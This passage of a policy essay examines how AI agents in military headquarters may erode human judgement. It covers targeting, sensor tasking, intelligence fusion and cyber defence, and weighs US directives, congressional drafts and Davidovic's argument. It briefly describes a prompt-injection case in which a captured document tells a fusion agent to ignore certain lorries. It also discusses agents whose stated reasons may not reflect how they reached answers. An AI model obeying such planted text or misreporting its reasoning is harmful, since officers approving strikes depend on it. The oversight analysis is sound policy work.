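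Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented practices for testing and evaluating AI, but did not assess how well people can supervise agents, because that requires experiments with human subjects. They warn against assuming that a system is overseen just because an operator is present. None of the experiments above gave serving officers a language model's drafts and a deadline. The War College game in which a team defended a flawed AI plan came closer, but it was one game with an old model.

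### Can less checking be reasonable?

An officer who checks a good agent less often may be making a sensible choice. Suppose one agent gets one target in 100 wrong and careful review catches 90% of its mistakes, so one target in 1,000 gets through with an error. A better agent gets only one target in 1,000 wrong. If a hurried officer catches just 10% of its mistakes, slightly fewer than one target in 1,000 gets through with an error, which is about the same as for the worse agent with careful review.

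The better agent also gives officers less practice at catching mistakes. At 50 files a day, an officer would see a mistake from the first agent every other day, but from the better one only once in 20 days. After several weeks of good files, she has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Reading carefully would still help, because it would leave only one error in 10,000 files from the better agent.

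This argument for less review depends on knowing how often the agent is wrong, and on its errors being independent. One outdated database can make dozens of files wrong at once, so a low error rate last month is poor evidence about this week's list, particularly if the list covers a different region.

### Coding agents and their users

Coding agents offer unusually detailed evidence because the software can record each approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with long experience.

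Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments when they need to intervene. In the terms used for weapons, these users moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", even though they faced no time pressure from an enemy.

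The interruptions suggest that at least some users were still paying attention. But a user may interrupt because she has changed her mind, so an interruption doesn't necessarily catch an error. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of experience, since people who distrusted the tool were probably less likely to keep using it. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in the more reassuring interpretation.

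Users who keep the approval step may not read what they approve. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests and warned that constant requests lead people to stop paying close attention. We can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the agent was good or the users were tired, and the same is true of an officer who approves 99 drafts in 100.

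*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* offers some evidence on whether the resulting work was worse, which neither set of figures shows. The study followed 802 developers at the company that let more changes skip human review. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later undid did not rise.

This result has two limits. Developers revert only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a company that reviews less may also notice less. Also, if output doubles while the share of reverted changes stays the same, the number of reverted changes doubles. That may be worthwhile for a software company, but a military that doubled its strikes with the same share of mistakes would make twice as many mistaken strikes.

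### What carries over to a headquarters

The tendency to approve without reading probably carries over from software to a military staff. Many developers relaxed their checks after a tool had served them well, even though no enemy was pressing them to work faster. Officers would have the same reason to relax theirs, and others such as a commander waiting for the order and a project leader who must report a shorter cycle each month.

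The good results carry over less well, because a staff cannot undo a strike the way a company can undo a bad change. Anthropic sampled actions that agents took through its public interface and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Evidence from Claude Code is therefore a better guide to how staffs will check supply timetables than to how they will check target lists.

Feedback is also much slower in war. A developer whose program crashes may hear about it the same afternoon. According to the officials, satellite images had revealed the error in the targeting database by 2018, but it was still there when missiles hit the school in Minab in 2026. Staff can also measure the wrong thing after a strike. Minab would have counted as a success if they had asked only whether the missiles reached their coordinates.

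Unlike most developers reviewing a colleague's code, officers reviewing targets face an enemy who may try to deceive them. If they approve anything that resembles last week's rocket stores, the enemy may learn to make a decoy, or even a civilian building, look like a rocket store, and the officers' experience would then make them easier to fool.

People in a headquarters can still catch an agent's mistakes when they have time and know the subject. At Fort Polk, section chiefs found invented names and wrong travel times in a draft of a plan that their own staff had made. But they were working on one brigade's orders and had nearly a day for each. Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, some of them from files that were years old.

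## Do the rules require a person's judgement in staff work, or only at the weapon?

US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, and officials promise that a person will decide on every strike. The public rules contain much less about the work that leads up to a strike, where most staff agents operate. Several of these rules were changing in 2026.

| Document | What it governs | Where it stands in December 2026 |
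|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapon systems | 2023 version; no public update |
| Joint targeting doctrine | how US staffs choose and attack targets | new version since April; unpublished |
| Presidential memorandum | AI in US defence and intelligence | in effect since 5 June |
| US defence bill for 2027 | the Pentagon's budget and duties | final text out on 8 December; not yet law |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | weapons that attack without human intervention | in negotiation until 2028 |

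### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The directive with the allowance for point defence weapons sorts weapons by who selects the target. According to Just Security, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, while a semi-autonomous one may attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

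The directive may not apply to an agent that drafts a target list, because the agent does not itself engage the targets. If an officer approves the list and a pilot attacks the targets, the directive applies to the aircraft's weapons. According to Just Security, it is unclear where agents that propose courses of action would fit among the Pentagon's definitions.

Whether a drone counts as semi-autonomous depends largely on what it means to select a target. Suppose an agent nominates 40 targets, an officer approves them all in ten minutes, or one every 15 seconds, and a drone attacks them. If approving a target is the same as selecting it, the drone is semi-autonomous, however little the officer thought about each one. If selecting a target means weighing the case for it, only the agent has selected them.

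The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal definition, so it doesn't settle the question. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level depends on the circumstances. Just Security lists the time available among the relevant factors. That flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a drone that hunts tanks. In a headquarters it could excuse the problem review is supposed to prevent, because an officer with 15 seconds per target could argue that 15 seconds was appropriate at that tempo.

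Even a carefully selected target can become ambiguous before the weapons reach it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A staff agent could make this question harder by updating the target file while the drones are in the air, because the agent would then be deciding which vehicles had been part of the formation the officer selected.

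CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the kill chain's software as a weapon system, including programs that combine sensor feeds, select targets and decide when to strike. This would bring the directive's requirement for human judgement much closer to the work staff agents do. But the senior officials who review autonomous weapons might not have to review the software, because it would probably count as semi-autonomous as long as an officer approves each target. The Pentagon would also have to decide which software counts as part of the weapon, since even an agent that corrects stock levels can affect the choice of missile.

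The law of war already applies to every attack, whether people or software did the staff work. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. The law doesn't set a minimum time to spend on each target.

The Pentagon also has broader guidelines for "responsible AI". *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials acknowledged that some weapons and other projects with AI did not follow the guidelines closely. Extending the directive to staff agents would therefore help only if the programmes that build those agents complied with it.

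### A doctrine in which AI can start an action

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American staffs choose and attack targets, but it has not published the text. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June, and *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises its findings. Under the existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, but the new version describes systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

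Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the key phrase as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the earlier lorry example, an officer who approves a tasking for the drone initiates the action, even if an agent drafted the tasking. If the agent diverts the drone while the officer watches, the agent initiates the action. "Human monitoring" could describe an officer who has twenty seconds to cancel the flight or one who reads about it in the log afterwards.

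The quoted sentence does not go so far as to end the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger, though Wondrasek thinks it does. An action might be a database search, a sensor tasking or a target nomination, none of which fires a weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select or strike targets, and the department gave the same assurance about Agent Network.

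Commanders have made similar promises. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that advanced AI could turn work that used to take hours or days into a matter of seconds. In June, commanders told Task & Purpose that AI was meant to speed up the kill chain, not to control it.

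The doctrine and the promises are compatible if AI may start every step except the last. Agents could find, fix and track a vehicle, nominate it and match a weapon to it before a person considered whether to attack. Cooper's promise would still hold, because he promised only that a person would make the final decision. He did not promise that this person would know how the agents had arrived at the target.

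A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from operations. It probably did not begin as a response to Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, then, although it points in the same direction. Doctrine influences how officers train, and so what they consider normal, though it does not by itself give any agent write access. A staff that expects AI to initiate actions may give an agent permissions that an earlier staff would have thought strange.

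### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

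The memorandum never mentions human judgement. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". An agent could meet this definition by waiting for approval or by acting first and letting an officer correct it. If the Pentagon relied on this definition in the new directive, it could let people supervise agents and correct them (on the loop) where it might previously have wanted people to approve actions first (in the loop). The memorandum doesn't require this, and the Pentagon could keep the old phrase and add the new definition.

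Trump also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, the computer systems that the armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on. This policy might matter more for staff agents, because it need not be limited to weapons and so could cover an agent that only writes orders. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the relevant rules.

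Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favours speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads it alongside an executive order on AI security and sees a more cautious approach than the administration took in 2025. The text partly supports both readings. It requires agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but it also requires rigorous testing. The 90-day deadline for the directive fits fast adoption better than rigorous testing, because testing how people supervise agents takes time.

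A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was due by 3 September, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also forecast its release by early that month. No new version had become public by early December, so outsiders still have only the 2023 text.

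Trump and Hegseth have also weakened a different kind of rule, the limits that AI companies put in their contracts. In January, Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum adds that no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government approves. The military has a good reason to want this, since a headquarters cannot base its plans on a model that its supplier might switch off. But together the two requirements leave the government to set nearly all the limits on what its agents may do.

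### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a more detailed standard in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what this means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. They would need adequate data for monitoring it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind target selection.

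The records could be valuable if the law covered staff agents. Suppose an agent read 40 reports about a farmhouse and showed an officer five. A log of all 40 would let an investigator find out what the officer never saw. A log of the "logic" would be less reliable, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it produced its answer. A record helps the officer only if she has time to read it before she approves the strike.

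The committee also wanted a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss in staff work might be a draft order for the wrong unit that somebody caught before it went out. Such cases show what reviewers are catching, but they are easy to forget when nobody is harmed. The draft also calls for the Pentagon to study how AI affects soldiers' essential skills. This matters for review because an officer who no longer prepares target files may lose the ability to tell a bad one from a good one.

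The testing provisions would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to ensure that systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

On nuclear weapons, the Senate draft also restricts AI in the final decision but not in the work that precedes it. It would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. A president could therefore make the launch decision personally, as the draft requires, from a list of targets that an agent had compiled.

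The senators' draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely supports the spread of agents. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June would tell the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and military AI, taking into account many of the same issues, but would leave more of the details to the department.

Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House committee released the final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. Both chambers still had to pass it at that point. Committee drafts often change before the final bill, so the June provisions are evidence of what each committee wanted rather than of what the law will require.

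### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

A British defence publication of November 2024 instead calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army education site. Read literally, this phrase might be easier to satisfy than the American one, because an officer who watches an agent and can stop it is overseeing it even if she has not judged any of its outputs. In practice, both phrases depend on how the people applying them interpret "appropriate".

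NATO's AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, covers AI in defence generally. Its principles include human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off. They are broad enough to apply to staff agents, but they don't specify how closely an officer should read a draft.

The UN negotiations concern weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, major military powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the states instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states will decide afterwards whether it should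 be binding.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the law of war already covers these technologies. Most participating governments disagreed, saying that the law's drafters did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

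Even a binding treaty might not cover most staff agents. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. An officer who approves each strike has intervened, so a treaty using this definition would not apply. States could extend the treaty to steps before the strike, but they have spent more than ten years discussing the weapons alone.

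### How judgement can disappear before the final approval

Davidovic argues that a person at the end of the process isn't enough when language-model agents combine data and manage battles in lethal operations. She accepts that other military uses of agents may be compatible with human control. She wrote in April 2026, before the memorandum and the Geneva conference.

Her argument starts with four features that make these agents useful:

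- Initiative: if one sensor gives a poor picture, the agent can task another. It can also decide whether it has enough evidence or should ask a person.
- Interpretation: a drone may film four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message suggests a different number. An agent can treat the mismatch as a clue, where older software might simply average the figures or discard one.
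- Pursuit of goals: told to keep control of the air over a sector, an agent can divide the job into surveillance, identifying threats and arranging interceptions. It can then reorder these tasks when a new aircraft appears on radar.
- Memory: an agent may raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern came before an ambush earlier in the operation.

Each of these transfers a judgement from a person to the agent. The agent settles what the staff will believe when it decides that the evidence is sufficient, and what they ought to do first when it puts one task ahead of another. Davidovic calls the power to make such decisions epistemic authority when they concern beliefs and normative authority when they concern morally or legally important choices.

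An agent's memory also makes its results harder to check. Two lorries may look the same to an officer, yet the agent flags only one because of something it recorded a week ago. The officer can't easily tell whether the agent had information she lacked or made a mistake.

Davidovic then considers why people want human judgement. Some think it makes weapons safer. Others want someone to hold responsible, think that human dignity requires a person to decide, or worry about the stability of institutions. Davidovic proposes a minimum that should partly satisfy all of them. A person's judgement must be part of the ordinary explanation and justification for a force striking one target and not another.

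Davidovic holds that collecting and interpreting data is often the main part of the explanation for a strike. If agents do this work, a person's judgement no longer explains much, even if an officer still approves every strike. She concludes that agents in these roles do not meet the requirement for human judgement and can't be justified on the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

Davidovic's argument for human judgement in staff work is stronger as an ethical argument than as a reading of current rules. The draft text of the UN expert group calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over lethal autonomous weapons. An agent that only combines data could violate this requirement only if it were extended to the earlier steps. Davidovic finds firmer support in a 2025 report by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which considers a system's whole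 life cycle and warns that human judgement may erode in decisions about force, but the report's advice does not bind governments.

### Judgement during testing, supervision and approval

International discussions already allow for some human judgement before deployment, and Davidovic considers the objection that people can exercise their judgement when they design and test an agent. She replies that an agent divides up its goals and changes its plans so freely that neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions would explain what it finally does.

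The Patriot case supports Davidovic on this point. Engineers had judged which flight paths should count as an anti-radiation missile, but it would be odd to say that they had judged the Tornado that Patriot mistook for one. It would be odder still to say that developers had judged the new situations in which an agent interprets new instructions. Her reply is weaker if the purpose of human judgement is safety, because a commander might reasonably prefer a well-tested agent that makes few errors to a badly tested one whose every output a tired officer has approved. Davidovic partly accepts this, since she also recommends better testing.

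People could also supervise an agent while it works. Davidovic agrees that true human oversight would satisfy at least some of those who insist on judgement. She doubts this is possible, because an agent processes too much for anyone to follow in real time. The supervisor would need a second agent to watch the first, and the second would also have to interpret what it saw. People would then be judging whether the agents performed as expected, not whether a farmhouse was a lawful target.

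Davidovic is too pessimistic about simple limits. The checking programs that Richard and colleagues describe can stop a drone from leaving its area without interpreting anything, and a person can fully understand such a limit. She herself recommends that some controls not depend on a language model's interpretation. But she is right about what these limits can't do, since a program can keep the drone inside its area without anyone having considered whether the lorry was worth following.

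The remaining objection, which is close to the Pentagon's position, is that an officer still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic answers with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling a suspect was near a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. She makes the decision and signs the papers, but the police officer's choice of evidence best explains the mistake.

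### When support becomes control

Commanders who say that AI speeds up the kill chain without controlling it are relying on a distinction staffs have long used, between informing a decision and making it. Omitting information is not enough to take over a decision. Intelligence officers left things out when they briefed generals long before computers existed, and the generals still made the decisions.

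Davidovic can reply that the general's intelligence officer is also a person. When a human staff leaves something out, an officer has usually judged that it didn't matter, and an investigator can ask why. Her minimum requires human judgement somewhere in the explanation, not necessarily the commander's. So the comparison with an ordinary staff doesn't defeat her argument, although it shows that a commander's reliance on other people's work is not the problem.

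The prosecutor's case is less convincing as a description of every staff, because she did not know that the video existed and had no way to see it. Suppose an agent reads 40 reports about a farmhouse and shows an officer five, all of which point to rockets. One of the other 35 says that a family moved in last week. If the officer can see only the five, she is in the prosecutor's position, and being careful will not help her. If she can open all 40 and has an hour to read them, she can find the one about the family and reject the target, and her judgement would then be the reason the farmhouse was not struck.

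If she had two minutes instead of an hour, she would be in almost the same position as at the start, because she could not read the other 35 reports. The agent, its permissions and her formal authority would be unchanged. Whether an agent supports or controls her decision therefore depends on what she can see and how long she has to look, as well as on who gives the order. This weakens Davidovic's claim that such agents always displace human judgement. It also weakens the official assurances, because the promise about the final decision would be true whether she had two minutes or an hour.

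The agent's omissions also matter. If it leaves out a possible target, the enemy may escape and the force may suffer as a result, but the omission does not cause a strike. If it leaves out a fact that counts against striking a target, people may die who would otherwise have lived. An officer who reviews only proposed strikes can catch the second kind of omission if she looks beyond the agent's summary, but she cannot catch the first because the agent never shows her that target.

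People lose facts too. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site at Minab had changed, but recorded the change where the main targeting database could not pick it up. A good agent might leave out fewer important facts than an overworked staff. If so, those who want human judgement mainly for safety could accept the agent, but those who want a person to answer for the decision would first need to know who would be responsible for what the agent omitted.

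Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, since armed forces and companies are already adopting them. Besides testing and controls, she recommends limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She also advises governments not to rely too heavily on human judgement where it has become "window dressing". This advice can be reconciled with her argument that the agents are unacceptable because they displace human judgement, since that argument assumes such judgement is necessary for ethical use. A government that gave up this assumption for the early steps would no longer have her reason to reject the agents, but it would have to say openly that no person judges those steps.

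A government that kept the premise would have to require more than a final approval. It could, for example, require that the officer have access to the original reports and enough time to read them. The Senate committee's draft goes some way towards this by requiring monitoring data and records, but Liang's account of it mentions no minimum time for review.

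## Which staff functions are most exposed?

Because the rules cover so little of the work before a strike, where agents begin to act on their own will depend largely on the task. They will probably start moving sensors on their own early, since that work is urgent, frequent and easy to reverse. Nominating targets and assessing damage matter more because they influence which strikes take place. Officers will probably keep signing off on both, but may do so without evaluating them.

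### What makes a function exposed

Six questions help to compare the functions:

- How fast does the output lose value? An instruction to follow a lorry may be useless after two minutes, while a campaign plan keeps for weeks.
- How many items arrive? The more there are, the less review time each one gets.
- Can someone undo a mistake? A drone can fly back to the bridge, but nobody can recall a shell.
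- How easily can a person check the output? An officer can compare a travel time with a map in a minute. Finding out who lives in a farmhouse may take all day.
- Does the output go straight into another machine? If it does, nobody has to read it in order to pass it on.
- Must someone sign for it? A signature makes a named person answerable.

Urgency and volume make review harder in every staff function. If mistakes also do little harm and no signature is required, a commander has good reason to give an agent written authority. A signature requirement rules that out, but an officer may still sign without reading. Delegation in practice is therefore most likely where officers must approve many urgent items that are each hard to check.

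### Moving sensors

Sensor tasking means deciding what each drone, radar or satellite observes, and when. An agent would identify missing information, choose a sensor to collect it and send that sensor the instruction.

The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, already has more of them than people can efficiently control by hand. According to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites* (2025), operators used to control each satellite individually. The agency's director, Chris Scolese, wanted users to be able to ask how many ships are in the Taiwan Strait and have the system choose which satellites to point where.

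In *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities* (May 2026), Scolese said his agency was fielding a framework for agents to coordinate actions across its systems. He also described planned "collection agents" that would monitor gaps in information and direct sensors towards new military priorities. Someone who asks about ships in a strait has judged that the ships matter but has not assessed any of the satellite taskings that follow. With a collection agent, software could also generate the initial question.

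Armed forces also want to track many moving targets at once. *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets* (2024), by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, concludes that this demand makes traditional tasking increasingly obsolete.

A commander might agree to delegate because review can waste more flying time than it saves. Suppose an officer's review takes three minutes and stops five bad moves in every 100, each of which would have wasted 40 minutes of flying. Review saves 200 minutes. But if ten of the 100 vehicles disappear during those three minutes, and finding each one again takes an hour, review wastes 600. On these invented figures, the agent should act without waiting. The answer changes if one of the five bad moves would have left a convoy without cover, because minutes of flying don't measure that loss.

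Competition for sensors is the main obstacle to delegation. Several units want the same drone, and those that don't get it will want to complain to a person. Scolese said that tests can easily verify tasking software, but that it is hard to prove an AI found the best solution. For example, anyone can confirm that a satellite photographed a strait, but it is much harder to tell whether a different photograph would have been more useful.

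### Combining intelligence

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from different sources into one account of what is happening. An agent might conclude that a vehicle in drone footage is the same one a patrol reported, and update the shared map.

Combining intelligence quickly can save lives. Scolese's example is Red Dot, a programme that combined intercepted signals with satellite images to locate roadside bombs in near real time, so that troops could avoid them. A false alarm might send a patrol on a detour, so there was little reason to delay a warning for further checks. There is much more reason to wait when a system identifies a building as a rocket store.

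Fusion is also harder to check than tasking. Scolese said its results can't always be verified immediately, partly because someone may be hiding what is being measured. An enemy could also try to deceive the agent directly. Richard and colleagues point out that a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction. A captured document could, for instance, contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore lorries on a certain road.

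Nobody normally signs off on changes to a map, which look like information rather than actions. A headquarters might therefore let agents do nearly all of its fusion without anyone deciding to delegate it.

### Nominating targets and choosing weapons

To nominate targets, an agent would search the combined picture for things that match the commander's priorities, write a file on each and rank them. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a book on Project Maven that says the programme has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. That would be one every 17 seconds, compared with one every 86 seconds on the first day of the war with Iran.

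Written delegation of target nomination is unlikely, because the commander has authority over the target list and officials have made promises about human decisions. A nomination is easy to withdraw before the strike, but this makes delegation safer only if somebody finds the mistake in time, and checking a file can take far longer than producing it. When there are many files and they are hard to check, officers come under pressure to approve files they have not judged.

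The next task is to match a weapon to the target, which the Department of War describes as determining "the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target". An agent would compare range, fuel, stocks and likely effect, then fill in the order. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that targets keep moving, so commanders must select available artillery units quickly. They expect automated target processing to shorten response times considerably.

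Much of the work of matching weapons to targets is arithmetic, and software can pass the result straight to a unit. But choosing the best weapon also takes judgement. Two weapons might both destroy a lorry, while only one would also bring down the house beside it. An agent that ranks weapons by time to strike could put that one first. After the Air Force's second planning experiment, Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that a person would have to check the AI's plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future". An officer can check a weapon choice faster than a target file, provided she accepts the file's description of the target.

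### Clearing airspace and fires

Before artillery fires, the staff checks that no friendly aircraft or troops are in the way. An agent would compare the shell's path with their positions and, if necessary, ask a helicopter pilot to move.

Aircraft positions go out of date quickly. A helicopter flying at 70 m/s covers 4.2 km while a shell spends a minute in the air. If an officer takes three minutes to approve the clearance, the helicopter flies another 12.6 km, and someone has to repeat the check. A slow approval can therefore make firing more dangerous.

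Most of the check is geometry, which ordinary software does more reliably than a language model. The software still depends on the positions it receives. The Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003 was not responding to identification requests, and if an aircraft is missing from the map, the software treats its airspace as empty.

A commander could sensibly let an agent block fire by itself but require a person to clear it, because a mistaken block delays a shot while a mistaken clearance may kill a friendly crew. That rule would be harder to maintain under bombardment, because every delayed shot leaves an enemy gun in action.

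### Assessing damage

Damage assessment establishes what a strike did. An agent would compare images from before and after the strike, draw on other reports and recommend whether to strike again.

A force that strikes 1,000 targets a day must assess 1,000 results. If an aircraft is still overhead, the staff may have only minutes to decide on a second strike, but many assessments can wait. Some are difficult even with plenty of time, because the bunker under a small hole in a roof may be wrecked or intact. Clouds and a shortage of sensors also slow the work, and an agent can do little about either.

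A damage assessment doesn't order any action, so a busy headquarters may have its most junior reviewers check it, or leave it unchecked. But a report that a target survived can return it to the target list, and the force also uses these reports to judge how well its targeting works. An agent that looks only for military damage may not record civilian deaths.

### Cyber defence at Army Cyber Command

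Cyber defenders find intruders in a network and shut them out. An agent would search activity logs, recognise an attack, and block an account or disconnect a computer. Of these functions, cyber defence is the most like point defence, because attacks can arrive faster than people can respond.

In the spring of 2026, the US Army and technology companies held an exercise in which an imagined enemy used AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapted to the Army's defences. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), participants discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that if AI only augmented people, the Army would be "more behind than we believe". He also told Breaking Defense that asking people to fix weaknesses faster was "just unrealistic".

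In October, Eubank explained that people at US Army Cyber Command watch agents perform routine tasks and a governance board decides which tasks the agents may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Each agent has the same work role as a human, and the teams of agents check in with people every day. He said all work had a human in the loop for now. In August he had said that people were still responsible for all risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

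Eubank told the October conference that the command had based these limits on what human operators had learned, and was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", DefenseScoop reported. He added that none of the agents had strayed yet.

On paper, this is fairly careful delegation, because the board can refuse a task or withdraw permission and knows what it has allowed. But an agent's good record under supervision is better evidence of how it will behave with supervision than without it. Speed also makes supervision harder. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check-in covers about three months of one person's work. "In the loop" is a fair description if people also approve each important action, but if the check-in is the main control, they are reviewing a summary of the work.

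Further automation is already under discussion. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that agents in a programme called Project Griffin would respond to attacks together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions. According to a solicitation described by DefenseScoop, a planned tool called IRON would respond through software that manages or protects computers, such as Microsoft Defender, which gives it write access. In the same article, an official warned that vulnerable agents would give attackers something else to exploit.

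Many defensive actions are suitable for an agent because staff can usually reconnect a computer that it has disconnected. However, while disconnecting a clerk's laptop for ten minutes is a nuisance, disconnecting the server that carries radar tracks to an air defence battery could be fatal. An enemy who understood the agent might provoke it into disconnecting that server.

Offensive operations lack this advantage, because a deleted file on an enemy's computer may be gone for good. US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations across the armed services, has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Yet *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes Army documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned platform, mainly for attack, whose agents would "autonomously navigate infrastructures"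 and neutralise targets, which can include deleting files. The programme is at an early stage, and an agent could navigate a network on its own but still need approval before deleting anything.

### Supply and short orders

Supply staff get fuel, ammunition and parts to units before they run out. An agent would forecast what each unit will use, place orders and adjust deliveries. Many of the items are routine, and a clerk can often correct a wrong quantity before the lorries leave. Its output can go straight into an ordering system. A commander could easily let an agent reorder cheap parts up to a spending limit.

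Most supply deliveries allow a person hours or days to review them, and somebody usually has to sign for valuable stock. Mistakes also become more serious near the front, because a delivery the next morning is too late for a battalion that runs out of shells during an attack.

Short orders that amend an existing plan, which armies call fragmentary orders, can be more urgent. Breaking Defense reported that one problem in the Air Force's third planning experiment was to reroute aircraft whose home base had been damaged. An agent could find a runway with enough fuel and space, then draft new instructions for each crew. A crew with 40 minutes of fuel left would want the order quickly, and an officer could check it fairly easily.

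Most amendments are harder to judge because they affect other units. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that reorders priorities across several levels of command. A change at the top leads to new tasks further down. The orders look the same whether the system has responded to fresh intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, so several battalions may already be moving by the time someone notices a misunderstanding.

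Orders go out in the commander's name, which discourages commanders from delegating authority in writing except in narrow cases such as diverting aircraft. But during a fast battle, an officer may approve the tenth amendment in an hour without checking it properly because the first nine were fine.

### Campaign planning

In campaign planning, staff arrange operations over weeks or months to reach a larger goal. An agent would draft and simulate options, and revise them as the situation changed. SpaceWar reports that US Space Command has begun using AI to support senior decisions, including at a summit whose results will feed into its 2026 campaign order.

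There is little pressure to let agents execute such plans, because few arrive, the commander signs them, and the staff usually has time to debate them. Canter (2026) divides a typical piece of Pentagon staff work into a requirement, an assignment, analysis, a deliverable and follow-through in *Automating the Action Officer*. He believes agencies can automate much of this work, but notes that many strategic problems are ambiguous and require abstract reasoning. An agent could assign the work and chase late contributions without choosing the strategy.

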